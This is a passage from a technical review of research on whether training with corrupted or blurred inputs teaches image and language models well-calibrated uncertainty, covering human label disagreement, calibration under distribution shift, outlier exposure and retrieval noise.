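Direct prediction separated pictures with differing labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.880 on house numbers and 0.853 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.758 and 0.791 for the two-step method. The chance of a wrong label depended only on the blur, so a network could do no better than measure the blur. If all four blur strengths were equally common, a perfect measurement would give an AUROC of 0.883. Direct prediction nearly matched this on house numbers, so the network had in effect learned to detect corruption very well.

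The other experiment used real disagreement between doctors, who had graded photographs of the back of the eye from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Direct prediction had an AUROC of 0.781 for identifying the photographs they disagreed on, compared with 0.766 for the best two-step model. This lead of 1.5 points was smaller than the leads of 12 and 6 points in the blur experiment. The leads are not strictly comparable, because Raghu and colleagues had improved the two-step model for the medical task from an initial AUROC of 0.734. The target was also noisier, because most photographs had only one to three grades.

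A network can therefore learn something about natural ambiguity from pictures if its training targets come from people's disagreement about them. Raghu and colleagues trained separate networks for blur and for disagreement among doctors, so they did not test whether a network that had learned from blur could predict the doctors' disagreement.

### What ordinary training achieves

Ordinary classifiers are already somewhat less confident on pictures that people label differently, so any special training has to do better than that. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, measured this for eight classifiers from three families, each trained with a single label per picture. The rank correlation between a model's uncertainty and the entropy of people's votes was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the uncertainty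 of all eight models gave 0.36 and 0.57, slightly above the best single model on each dataset. Kirchhof and colleagues' 0.29 is within the single-model range for CIFAR-10H, so their purpose-built measure of certainty did no better than ordinary class probabilities.

Singh and Pakrashi also counted the pictures on which all eight models gave the same answer but people were divided. These made up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. They call such pictures a critical failure because agreement among the models hides the ambiguity that people see.

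The figure for CIFAR-10H overstates the problem. Singh and Pakrashi counted people as divided if even one of 51 votes differed from the rest, so a single careless click was enough. If people clicked on a wrong class 2% of the time, 64% of clear pictures (1 − 0.98⁵¹) would count as dividing them, the same share as in CIFAR-10H. They also compared 51 people with only eight models. At the same error rate, eight people would agree on 85% of clear pictures, about as often as the eight models agreed on CIFAR-10H (83.5%).

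But careless clicks can't explain all of the disagreement. The minority votes often went to a similar class, such as horse for a deer or dog for a cat, whereas random clicks would be spread over all the classes. The result for FER+ is more convincing, because no face had more than ten votes and the average entropy was much higher, at 0.247 compared with 0.075. The entropy of the votes still averaged 0.156 on the half of the faces for which the models' average confidence was above 95%.

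Ordinary training does better in some fields. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports a strong correlation between a classifier's confidence and the agreement among annotators of tissue images. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) reports that, on all three of its datasets of subjective judgements, models trained on majority votes had lower confidence where annotators disagreed more. A model trained on corrupted inputs might therefore do well on ambiguous inputs for reasons unrelated to the corruption.

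Networks can learn more about ambiguity when their labels reflect it. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the shares of human votes for each class in CIFAR-10H instead of single labels. The networks became much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones, and their class probabilities were closer to the human votes on new pictures. But collecting 51 votes per picture is expensive, and the main advantage of corrupted inputs is that their labels are cheap.

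### Detectors of ambiguity and detectors of corruption

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, tested whether methods that find damaged pictures also find ambiguous ones. They generated their own ambiguous pictures because ordinary datasets contain few. For example, they examined the 300 handwritten digits on which a classifier was least certain, out of a standard test set of 10,000, and selected only 18 as possibly ambiguous.

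They used autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few numbers and then rebuild it. They trained each one on only two classes, such as 3 and 8, so that the compressed versions of each class formed a separate cluster. Rebuilding a picture from a point between the clusters often gave a digit that could be read either way. They made pictures of clothing the same way, although some of these show impossible objects, such as a cross between a shoe and a bag.

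They then tested 16 methods of flagging uncertain inputs. The table shows how well four of them separate ambiguous or corrupted pictures from ordinary ones, measured by AUROC. The third measures how far a network's internal activity on a picture is from its activity on the training data, and the fourth measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the picture.

| Method | Digits: ambiguous | Digits: corrupted | Clothing: ambiguous | Clothing: corrupted |
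|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of class probabilities | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence of 20 networks | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Distance from training activity | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Methods based on class probabilities detected ambiguity very well and corruption fairly well. Measuring distance from the training data worked well for corruption but failed on ambiguity, where its scores were below 0.5 because it tended to rate ambiguous pictures as more normal than ordinary ones. A model can therefore detect corruption well and still fail to detect ambiguity. Under the corruption-detection view, models trained on level-based targets should show this same pattern.

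The high scores for ambiguity depend on the 20,000 generated ambiguous pictures that Weiss and colleagues added to the training data for each task. Networks they trained without these pictures were still less certain about ambiguous digits than ordinary ones, with an average entropy of 0.73 versus 0.10 in their class probabilities. But the two most probable classes were the two intended ones for only 32% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 95% after training with ambiguous examples. Some of the uncertainty may have arisen because the generated pictures looked unfamiliar, not because they were ambiguous.

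In medical segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, ambiguity can affect only part of the image. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Maganti and Gowda, 2026) used 20 retinal photographs in which two people had separately traced the blood vessels. They disagreed on 5.3% of the pixels, nearly all of them within two pixels of a vessel's edge. The models had ordinary training, and their uncertainty identified the disputed pixels with an AUROC of about 0.81. Within the disputed pixels, however, it distinguished the models' right answers from their wrong ones barely better than chance.

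The second result is not necessarily a failure. On a disputed pixel, one person marked a vessel and the other did not, so any answer the model gives will be wrong according to one of them. If the image leaves the question open, the right confidence is about 50% on all such pixels, and no score can predict which answers will match the person chosen as the reference. A model could beat chance only by learning that person's habits. The better test for natural ambiguity is therefore whether the model is more uncertain on disputed inputs than on others.

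### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have trained a model on level-based targets and then compared its confidence with disagreement among annotators. CSP's gains on unaltered images do not show whether confidence would match such disagreement, because POPE's questions about whether an object is present have definite answers.

The most similar method is mixup, which blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% deer and 30% truck gets the label "70% deer, 30% truck", so the label depends only on how the program altered the picture. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on these artificial labels matched human votes less well than networks trained on the votes themselves. One reason they give is that mixup treats all pairs of classes alike, whereas people confuse a deer with a horse far more often than with a truck. But networks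 trained on votes are a demanding comparison, and a level-based method would show some transfer if it did better than ordinary training.

The experiment would be cheap, because the data and most of the methods exist. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and CIFAR-10H supplies votes for its 10,000 test pictures. One could train three versions of the same network on the same severely cropped pictures:

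- The first would have level-based targets, with softer labels for smaller crops, as in *Soft Augmentation*.
- The second would be the control group. Its labels would be softer by the same average amount, but equally so for every crop.
- The third would have ordinary labels and a separate confidence output with an outcome-based target. This output would have to learn from pictures kept out of the rest of the training, since a network gets almost all of its own training pictures right.

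The measure would be the rank correlation between each network's uncertainty and the entropy of the votes on uncropped test pictures. A network could not improve its score by being uniformly less confident, because that would leave the rank correlation unchanged. With 10,000 pictures, the sampling error in the correlation is only about 0.01, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 would be easy to detect. Differences between training runs could be larger than the sampling error, so each version would need several runs.

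If corrupted inputs teach uncertainty, the network with level-based targets should have a clearly higher correlation than the control. If they teach only corruption detection, that network's correlation should be no higher, and perhaps lower, because its training pushes confidence towards 100% on every uncropped picture, including the ambiguous ones. If confidence has to be scored against the model's own answers, only the third network should beat the control.

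A positive result for level-based targets should be checked by repeating the comparison on pictures in which the whole animal or vehicle is visible. In some of the test pictures the animal is already partly outside the frame, and people probably disagree about these more often. A network that had only learned to recognise cropping would also give them low confidence, which would raise its correlation with human disagreement. FER+ would be a harder test, because a cropped face has little in common with a face that looks both sad and angry.

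### Models that see better than people

The experiment uses people's votes as the standard for how uncertain a model should be, but a model may classify pictures more accurately than people do. In Singh and Pakrashi's own results, most of the models were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures on which the models agreed and people did not. Confidence close to 100% was therefore well calibrated on these pictures, and a model that copied the spread of the votes would have been underconfident.

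Votes also reflect the voters' own inconsistency. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the person whose labels served as the reference relabelled 232 camera frames after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels, but 94% of the frames given a visibility rating both times stayed within one step of the first rating. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people rated how certain they were about ambiguous pictures, and five of them repeated the task five months later. The rank correlation was 0.79 between their first and second ratings and 0.67 between different people. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the voters rather than the picture, because they differ from each other in lasting ways and also change their minds.

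Singh and Pakrashi reply that the objection holds only where somebody knows the right answer. When a model is in use, nobody does, and decisions then depend on the model's uncertainty. This is a good reason to want reliable uncertainty estimates, but not to base them on human votes. If a model has been right on 99.8% of similar pictures, its users have good reason to trust it on the next one, even if people would disagree about that picture.

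Whether human votes are the right standard for a model's uncertainty depends on the kind of question. Weiss and colleagues call a picture truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero given the picture. This definition does not refer to human judgement, and no model can resolve such ambiguity, because the necessary information is not in the picture. They expect human disagreement to match it only in simple tasks that people have mastered, such as reading digits. When the task is to label the emotion in a face, people's judgements are a large part of what makes a label correct, so votes are a reasonable standard even for a very capable model. Whether an animal is a deer is a matter of fact, so votes are only a proxy for the probability that a label is correct.

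Raghu and colleagues tested disagreement as a stand-in for error on a smaller set of eye photographs. Each photograph had many separate grades from specialists, plus a final grade that three doctors had agreed on after discussing the case. Networks trained to predict disagreement also predicted where the majority of the separate grades would differ from the agreed grade, with an AUROC of up to 0.81, compared with 0.79 for the best two-step model. Doctors' disagreement therefore carries information about their errors, but it may reveal little about the errors of a model, which may make mistakes on different cases.

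For factual questions, researchers can avoid the problem by collecting ambiguous pictures whose answer is known from another source. A photographer could photograph the distant animal from behind and then from the side, using the side view to identify it and only the view from behind in the test. If people were evenly split on such pictures but a model was right on 95% of them, the model should be 95% confident, and the votes would be misleading. If the model was right on only half, it should be as unsure as the people are.

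## Transfer to unseen corruptions and real distribution shift

A model trained on noisy images will be used on images that differ from its training data. Some will be noisier than any it was trained on, and others will have a different fault, such as rain on the lens. Many will have no fault but will come from a new hospital or scanner, or be taken from an odd viewpoint. On these, a model that had learned only to detect corruption would stay confident while its accuracy fell.

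Most research on distribution shift measures only accuracy. Calibration has to be measured separately, since a network that classifies just 30% of shifted images correctly can still be well calibrated.

### Stronger damage of the same kind

Good behaviour on stronger noise of the same type would do little to show whether a model has learned real uncertainty or only how to detect noise. A pure corruption detector could also pass this test, since the small noise estimator that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained stayed accurate on noise stronger than any in its training.

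A harder version uses adversarial examples, which are pictures that a program has altered slightly in whatever way best makes a network answer wrongly. The usual defence is to train the network on such pictures with their original, full-confidence labels. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, lowered the labels instead. Let δ be the largest change the program made to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε the largest change it was allowed to make. The label then gives the correct class a weight of

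λ = (1 − δ/ε)^10

and divides the remaining weight equally among all the classes. With ten classes, a change of a tenth of the maximum size gives the correct class a target of 41%. At half the maximum size, the target is already 10%, the same as a guess.

This is a level-based target, and the reasoning behind it resembles that of Hafner and colleagues, who hoped that uncertainty taught at the edge of the training data would extend beyond it. Predicting an even spread over the classes, rather than certainty about one class, is sensible for almost any strange picture.

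To test this, Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 99% of the correctly classified clean pictures passed. Several attack programs searched for altered versions of each test picture that the network would get wrong but that would still pass the threshold. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers among the pictures that passed, using the most successful attack on each picture. "Usual" is a network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures with full-confidence labels.

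| Permitted change | House numbers, usual | House numbers, lowered labels | CIFAR-10, usual | CIFAR-10, lowered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 per value (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Up to 0.06 per value | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Root of summed squares up to 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Any change to a few pixels | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

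Low confidence extended well to larger changes on house numbers. It hardly extended at all on the more varied photographs in CIFAR-10, where 92.4% is almost as bad as the usual network's 93.7%. The results for other kinds of change are better, but the one in the third row must be too good. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so if none of them changes by more than 0.03, the root of the summed squares is at most 0.03 × √3072 = 1.66, which is within the third row's limit of 2. Every change allowed in the first row was therefore also allowed in the third, and a perfect attack would have done at least about as well there. The lower figures mean that the attack programs missed many successful changes, though they missed far fewer with the usual network.

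Ordinary corruptions are an easier test because nobody chooses them to fool the network. Two networks were tested on a version of CIFAR-10 corrupted with blur, noise and other damage that neither had seen in training. The network trained with lowered labels misclassified 8.5% of the pictures it accepted, compared with 12.3% for the network trained normally. On clean pictures, the figures were 6.7% and 7.4%, so the damage added 1.8 percentage points to the error rate with lowered labels and 4.9 with normal training.

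This finding about confidence favours the view that level-based targets teach something general. But it does not rule out corruption detection, because Stutz and colleagues report a single average across all the corruptions, and a network could lower that average by rejecting only the most heavily damaged pictures.

### New types of damage

The classic result on accuracy is discouraging. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. A network trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type by a large margin, but the training usually didn't improve its accuracy on other types and sometimes reduced it. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two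 look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other.

Training on more types of distortion did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on all their distortions except one of these two noises, it reached high accuracy on the eight types in its training data but only 11% to 14% on the excluded noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

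They did not report confidence, but the result shows a risk in tying confidence to the level of damage. If a network has learned that it gets 70% of pictures right at a certain strength of uniform noise, and it treats salt-and-pepper noise of similar strength the same way, it would be 70% confident but right only about 12% of the time. A confidence target fitted to one type of damage can therefore be wrong by almost 60 percentage points on another, even if the network estimates the amount of damage perfectly.

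The studies that measured confidence are more encouraging, at least for mild damage. Qin and colleagues' AutoLabel improved calibration even on types of damage not used in training. Du and colleagues' vision-language model also lowered its confidence on unseen types, as it had been trained to do, but it became barely better at detecting its errors there. Mixing many types of damage in training may not fix this, since Siedel and colleagues' accuracy gains from softer labels vanished when they did so.

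### Fitting a calibrator to noisy pictures

Corruption can also help after training, when the network itself no longer changes. A calibrator is a simple function that converts a trained network's confidence into a better-calibrated value. Engineers fit it on validation pictures, which are labelled pictures held back from training. The most common calibrator is temperature scaling. If the network gives class *i* a raw score zᵢ, its confidence after scaling is

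confidence = largest of exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling uses the temperature T that makes the correct labels of the validation pictures most probable. If two classes have scores of 5 and 2, the confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 3, but the predicted class stays the same. Another calibrator, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases from the network's confidence to its measured accuracy, so it can correct high and low confidences by different amounts.

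Calibrators fitted on clean images often fail on changed ones. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) applied temperatures tuned on ordinary ImageNet images to three difficult variants of the dataset. This generally did not help, and in a few cases it did considerable harm.

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) proposed fitting the calibrator on noisy images instead. The method measures the network's accuracy on clean validation images, then sets ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from random guessing up to the clean accuracy. For a network with 90% accuracy on ten classes, the levels would be 10%, 19%, 28% and so on up to 90%. The method searches for the strength of Gaussian noise that brings the network to each level and adds noise of each strength to the validation images.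 It then fits an ordinary calibrator on the ten noisy sets combined.

This use of corruption is outcome-based, because the calibrator learns by comparing the network's outputs with the correct labels. It never receives the noise level, either as an input or as a confidence target. If the network still recognised most pictures through heavy noise, the calibrator would leave the network's confidence high. The noise only supplies enough wrong answers, across the whole range of difficulty, for the calibrator to learn from.

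Tomani and colleagues then tested the calibrators on other alterations, using rotations, shears, shifts and zooms for CIFAR-10 and corruptions such as blur, fog and compression for ImageNet. The table shows the average ECE over all of these alterations, before calibration and after fitting the calibrators on clean or noisy pictures.

| Network | No calibrator | Temperature, clean | Temperature, noisy | Isotonic, clean | Isotonic, noisy |
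|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-10 MobileNetv2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
| ImageNet ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet ResNet152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
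| ImageNet VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| ImageNet DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| ImageNet EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

Fitting isotonic regression on noisy pictures improved its results for all 11 networks, lowering average ECE from 0.175 to 0.077 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.139 to 0.049 on ImageNet. The ImageNet corruptions included other kinds of pixel noise, which are similar to the noise used for fitting. That similarity cannot explain the gains on CIFAR-10, where the test pictures were rotated, because rotation adds no noise.

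Fitting temperature scaling on noisy pictures did not help every network, although Tomani and colleagues describe the noisy pictures as better for all of them. On ImageNet, the ECE of ResNet50 barely changed (0.049 and 0.050), and that of VGG19 doubled from 0.045 to 0.093, which was higher than with no calibrator. MobileNetv2 improved with noisy pictures, but its ECE was also higher than with no calibrator. Tomani and colleagues blame the method's single parameter, since the same temperature has to serve both clean pictures and barely recognisable ones. On clean ImageNet pictures, temperature scaling fitted on noise was about as badly calibrated as no calibrator. Isotonic regression avoided this problem and kept the error low at all levels of damage.

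Tomani and colleagues also compared Gaussian noise with a more varied set of alterations (speckle noise, blur, spatter and stronger colours). With temperature scaling and the VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise gave the best ECE (0.053), followed by the varied set (0.102) and clean pictures (0.158). They take this as evidence that Gaussian noise represents shifts in general. Another possible reason is that they had tuned the strength of the Gaussian noise so that accuracy fell evenly to chance, and covering every level of difficulty may matter more for calibration than matching the type of damage.

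The gains in calibration imply little about whether the network can identify its errors. A calibrator receives only the network's scores, so it cannot detect an error that the scores don't reflect. In the same VGG19 test, the ECE fell by two-thirds, but the Brier score, here summed over the classes, fell only from 0.603 to 0.565, partly because no classifier could score well on images altered beyond recognition.

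### Noise-made outliers and real ones

Image classifiers in use sometimes receive pictures that belong to none of their classes, as when an animal classifier is given a photograph of a bus. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, taught classifiers to give low confidence to such outliers by fine-tuning them on examples, with equal probability for every class as the target. They then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier that had not appeared in training.

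Hendrycks and colleagues first tried to make outliers simply by adding noise to the training images, as Hafner and colleagues had done with flight records. The classifier soon memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for this attempt, but it directly tests whether Hafner and colleagues' method extends to images, and it failed as the corruption-detection view predicts.

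Real photographs worked much better. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR classifiers on a large, varied collection of small pictures from the web, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. Here the AUROC is the chance that an outlier gets lower confidence than an ordinary picture, so it measures how well the classifier detects outliers rather than errors. It rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, artificial outliers from an image generator raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896, and real pictures then raised it to 0.972.

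The outliers used in training did not have to resemble those in the test. A house-number classifier trained with photographs of natural scenes as outliers could also detect emojis. The variety of the outliers was more important. When CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained with outliers from ten classes, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 78.5%. With thirty classes it rose to 85.1%, and adding more classes barely helped. Fifty thousand pictures were almost as useful as the whole collection of 80 million.

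Low confidence in Stutz and colleagues' networks spread to inputs far from the training data, but this result doesn't show whether the networks learned real uncertainty or noise detection. The test started with images of random pixels, and a program made small changes to raise the network's confidence as much as possible. None of the resulting images passed the confidence threshold, compared with 83% for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network. However, random pixels still look like noise after small changes, so a noise detector would reject them too. Their method does have an advantage over training on random noise, because the attack program searches for new weaknesses as the network changes, leaving no fixed pattern to memorise. This may be why the method extended to other types of damage.

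Exposure to real outliers also improved calibration on test sets that mixed ordinary pictures with outliers. But an outlier in these tests never has a right answer, so low confidence is always correct. Calibration is harder for a picture of a familiar animal in an unfamiliar place, because the network may well recognise the animal.

### Synthetic damage and natural change

Researchers could rely on synthetic tests if a network's behaviour under blur and noise predicted its behaviour in new places. Two large studies tested whether this holds for accuracy, and their results appear to conflict.

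Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They first separated robustness from general ability. Suppose one network gets 80% right on the ordinary test and 75% on new photographs, while another gets 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on both, yet it loses 14 points instead of five. Taori and colleagues therefore used 78 standard networks to find the accuracy β that one would expect on the new photographs, given accuracy on the ordinary ones. They defined effective robustness as

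ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on ordinary photographs)

A network that follows the general trend has an effective robustness (ρ) of zero. Among the networks with special training, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, the harder set of new photographs on which Soft Augmentation improved calibration. One therefore explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (−0.05).

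Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, but not consistently. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that models learn things from varied real pictures that they don't learn from noise, although that finding is about confidence rather than accuracy.

In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued in effect that the usual sets of corruptions are badly chosen. They measured how much training on each of 40 corruptions helped with each of the others, and used the results to divide the corruptions into six groups, including blurs, changes of lighting, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. They also measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each corruption. The average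 correlation between these losses was 0.67 for corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for corruptions in different groups.

Tests with corruptions from more groups predicted natural robustness better. Results on six corruptions from two groups had an average correlation of 0.668 with the loss of accuracy on five natural image datasets. The correlation was 0.716 when the six corruptions came from six groups. Using three corruptions from each group raised it to 0.748, compared with 0.702 and 0.650 for two standard sets of corruptions. On ImageNet-V2, however, both standard sets predicted the loss better than the selection with three per group.

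These correlations are far higher than 0.24, probably because Laugros and colleagues did not subtract the part that general ability explains. They compared raw losses of accuracy, and a generally better network may lose less under both synthetic and natural changes. That comparison may be enough for choosing between two networks. Taori and colleagues' measure is more relevant to what training on corruption teaches, because it tests whether robustness to corruption adds anything beyond general ability.

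Neither study measured confidence, so they can't show that a network trained on level-based targets would be overconfident in a new place. But their results suggest that a confidence curve fitted to noise may not suit other changes. If a network's losses under noise and under poor lighting are almost unrelated, the right confidence under one poorly predicts the right confidence under the other.

### New hospitals, scanners and viewpoints

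Tomani and colleagues tested their noise-fitted calibrators on one natural shift, ObjectNet, which contains 50,000 photographs of objects rotated to unusual angles, seen from unusual viewpoints and set against varied backgrounds. They used a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, which includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. On these classes, all five calibrators had a lower ECE when fitted on noisy pictures than on clean ones. Confidence also fell on the other 200 classes, which the network could not name correctly.

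This is real transfer from noise to changes that don't damage the picture, but it could have a simple cause. Networks trained on ImageNet find ObjectNet hard and are overconfident on it, so any calibrator that lowers confidence on every picture will reduce calibration error. Temperature scaling is the clearest example because it uses one temperature for all pictures. Fitting that temperature on noise can make the network more or less confident overall, but it can't teach the network that a chair seen from below is harder to recognize than one seen from the front.

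A much broader test of calibration came from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test pictures differ from the training pictures for real reasons:

- Three medical tasks involved mammograms from other scanners, and chest X-rays and retinal photographs from other equipment and patient populations.
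- A fourth involved tissue slides stained by a different procedure.
- Two tasks had familiar categories with new subtypes.
- The remaining two had wildlife photographs from new locations, and other types of image after training on photographs.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared ten calibrators, combined with five ways of training the networks, but none of the calibrators used corrupted pictures. In their review of earlier work, they argue that the noise-based fitting of Tomani and colleagues can work only as far as the random alterations resemble the shifts met in use, but they did not test that method. They did test density-aware calibration, a later method led by Tomani, which adjusts confidence according to how far a picture lies from known ones in the network's internal representation. It helped considerably on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides and had little effect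 on many of the other tasks.

For single networks, adding a few unrelated pictures to the calibration set helped most. These were photographs of textures, the same for every task, and about one for every ten ordinary calibration pictures was enough. They improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even reading X-rays. Once every calibrator used these pictures, the calibrators did not differ significantly. Plain temperature scaling did at least as well as energy-based calibration, a recent method designed for shifted data.

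Temperature scaling adjusts confidence in the same way for every picture, so the texture photographs can only have changed the general level of confidence and cannot have helped it recognise an unfamiliar scanner. As one would expect from such a change, on five of the eight tasks calibration improved under shift but worsened on familiar data. When Roschewitz and colleagues averaged the predictions of three networks, the texture photographs often made calibration under shift worse, possibly because averaging had already lowered confidence enough.

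Training networks to be less confident had a similar effect. Among uncalibrated networks, those trained with both label smoothing and a penalty on very concentrated predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks with new subtypes, their ECE was half that of ordinary networks. Neither technique corrupts the images, which strengthens the doubt about Soft Augmentation's good result on ImageNet-V2.

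A method based on corruption should therefore have to beat two simple alternatives on real shifts: uniformly softer labels and a calibrator fitted on unrelated images. Since all three can lower ECE by reducing confidence on every input, the comparison should use error-detection AUROC within each hospital or location.

### Vision-language models

Some recent studies of vision-language models measure only performance. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) altered the image, the text or both while training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It found that altering the text recovered most of the model's robustness to reworded questions, but that robustness to altered images required altered images in training. In *Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026), training on artificial changes in appearance improved five models' performance on real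 types of image they had not seen in training. The prompts also described each type of image, so the gain does not come from the altered images alone. Synthetic changes can evidently prepare such models for real ones, at least when the changes are varied and the goal is a correct answer rather than well-calibrated confidence.

Ferdous's *Bigger or Cheaper?* provides a baseline for confidence because it tested Qwen2-VL models that had no special training on damaged images. Each question asked which of four foods a photograph showed. Ferdous set a threshold of internal confidence at which each model would answer 90% of clean pictures, then kept it fixed while adding six kinds of damage that phone cameras produce.

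| Model and pictures | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Confident errors, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2B, severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2B, severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7B, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

The larger model made no confident errors in any of the 18 damaged conditions, but it did this by leaving questions unanswered. In severe low light, it would have been right on 80 of the 100 pictures but answered only 39, so it withheld 41 right answers along with 20 wrong ones. Its stated confidence was far less useful, and was close to chance in low light.

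The model made no errors in 39 answers, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, and telling a food apart from random alternatives is easy. Still, if a model of this size already has an internal signal that remains usable when moved from clean pictures to kinds of damage it never trained on, training on corruption adds less there than its supporters suppose. It would help more with smaller models, whose confidence threshold failed under glare, and with stated confidence.

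## Transfer from missing information to missing knowledge

Suppose a dog owner asks a language model how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this as an example of a question that a model should decline to answer. If someone asks what year a small local brewery opened, the question is complete and has an answer, but the model may never have learned it. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the dose and epistemic for the brewery.

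A model can tell that the dog's weight is missing by reading the prompt, but it can't tell whether it knows the year by reading the brewery question. It could therefore learn to admit doubt about damaged prompts and still answer the brewery question with full confidence. Text is a good medium for testing this because researchers can delete one sentence and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

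### NOVA

Language models often answer questions using passages retrieved by a search program, for example from Wikipedia, and some of these passages are wrong or useless. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied how such passages affect the confidence that models state. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading passages that support a wrong answer, related passages that share the question's topic but do not answer it, and irrelevant passages.

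When Llama-3.1-8B received only a passage containing the right answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.09 over four question sets. Adding two related passages raised it to about 0.14, and adding two irrelevant ones raised it to about 0.16. Two misleading passages raised it to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on their order. The model's confidence stayed about the same with misleading passages and rose slightly when the extra passages were useless but not misleading.

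Liu, Wang and colleagues drew up three rules for what a model should do instead:

- **Conflict independence:** if passages contradict each other, the model should give the answer and confidence that it would give without any passages.
- **Noise invariance:** irrelevant passages should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- **Parametric fallback:** if no passage helps, the model should rely on its own knowledge, which is stored in its parameters.

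Noise invariance and parametric fallback are the opposite of a level-based target. If a model can already name the capital of France, three passages about beekeeping should not change its confidence, whereas a level-based target would lower it. Conflict independence has the same stated aim but works differently in the paper's own example. Three passages name three different home planets for a character in *The Simpsons*, and the trained model reduces its confidence to 10%. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model detecting the contradiction, not to uncertainty about its own knowledge of the programme.

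To make the training data, the researchers gave each model HotpotQA questions with three passages each. Some sets of passages included a contradiction, some mixed the right passage with useless ones, and some had no helpful passage. The model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the set as a whole pointed to one answer. It then applied the rules, answered, and stated its confidence. It did this 16 times for each question.

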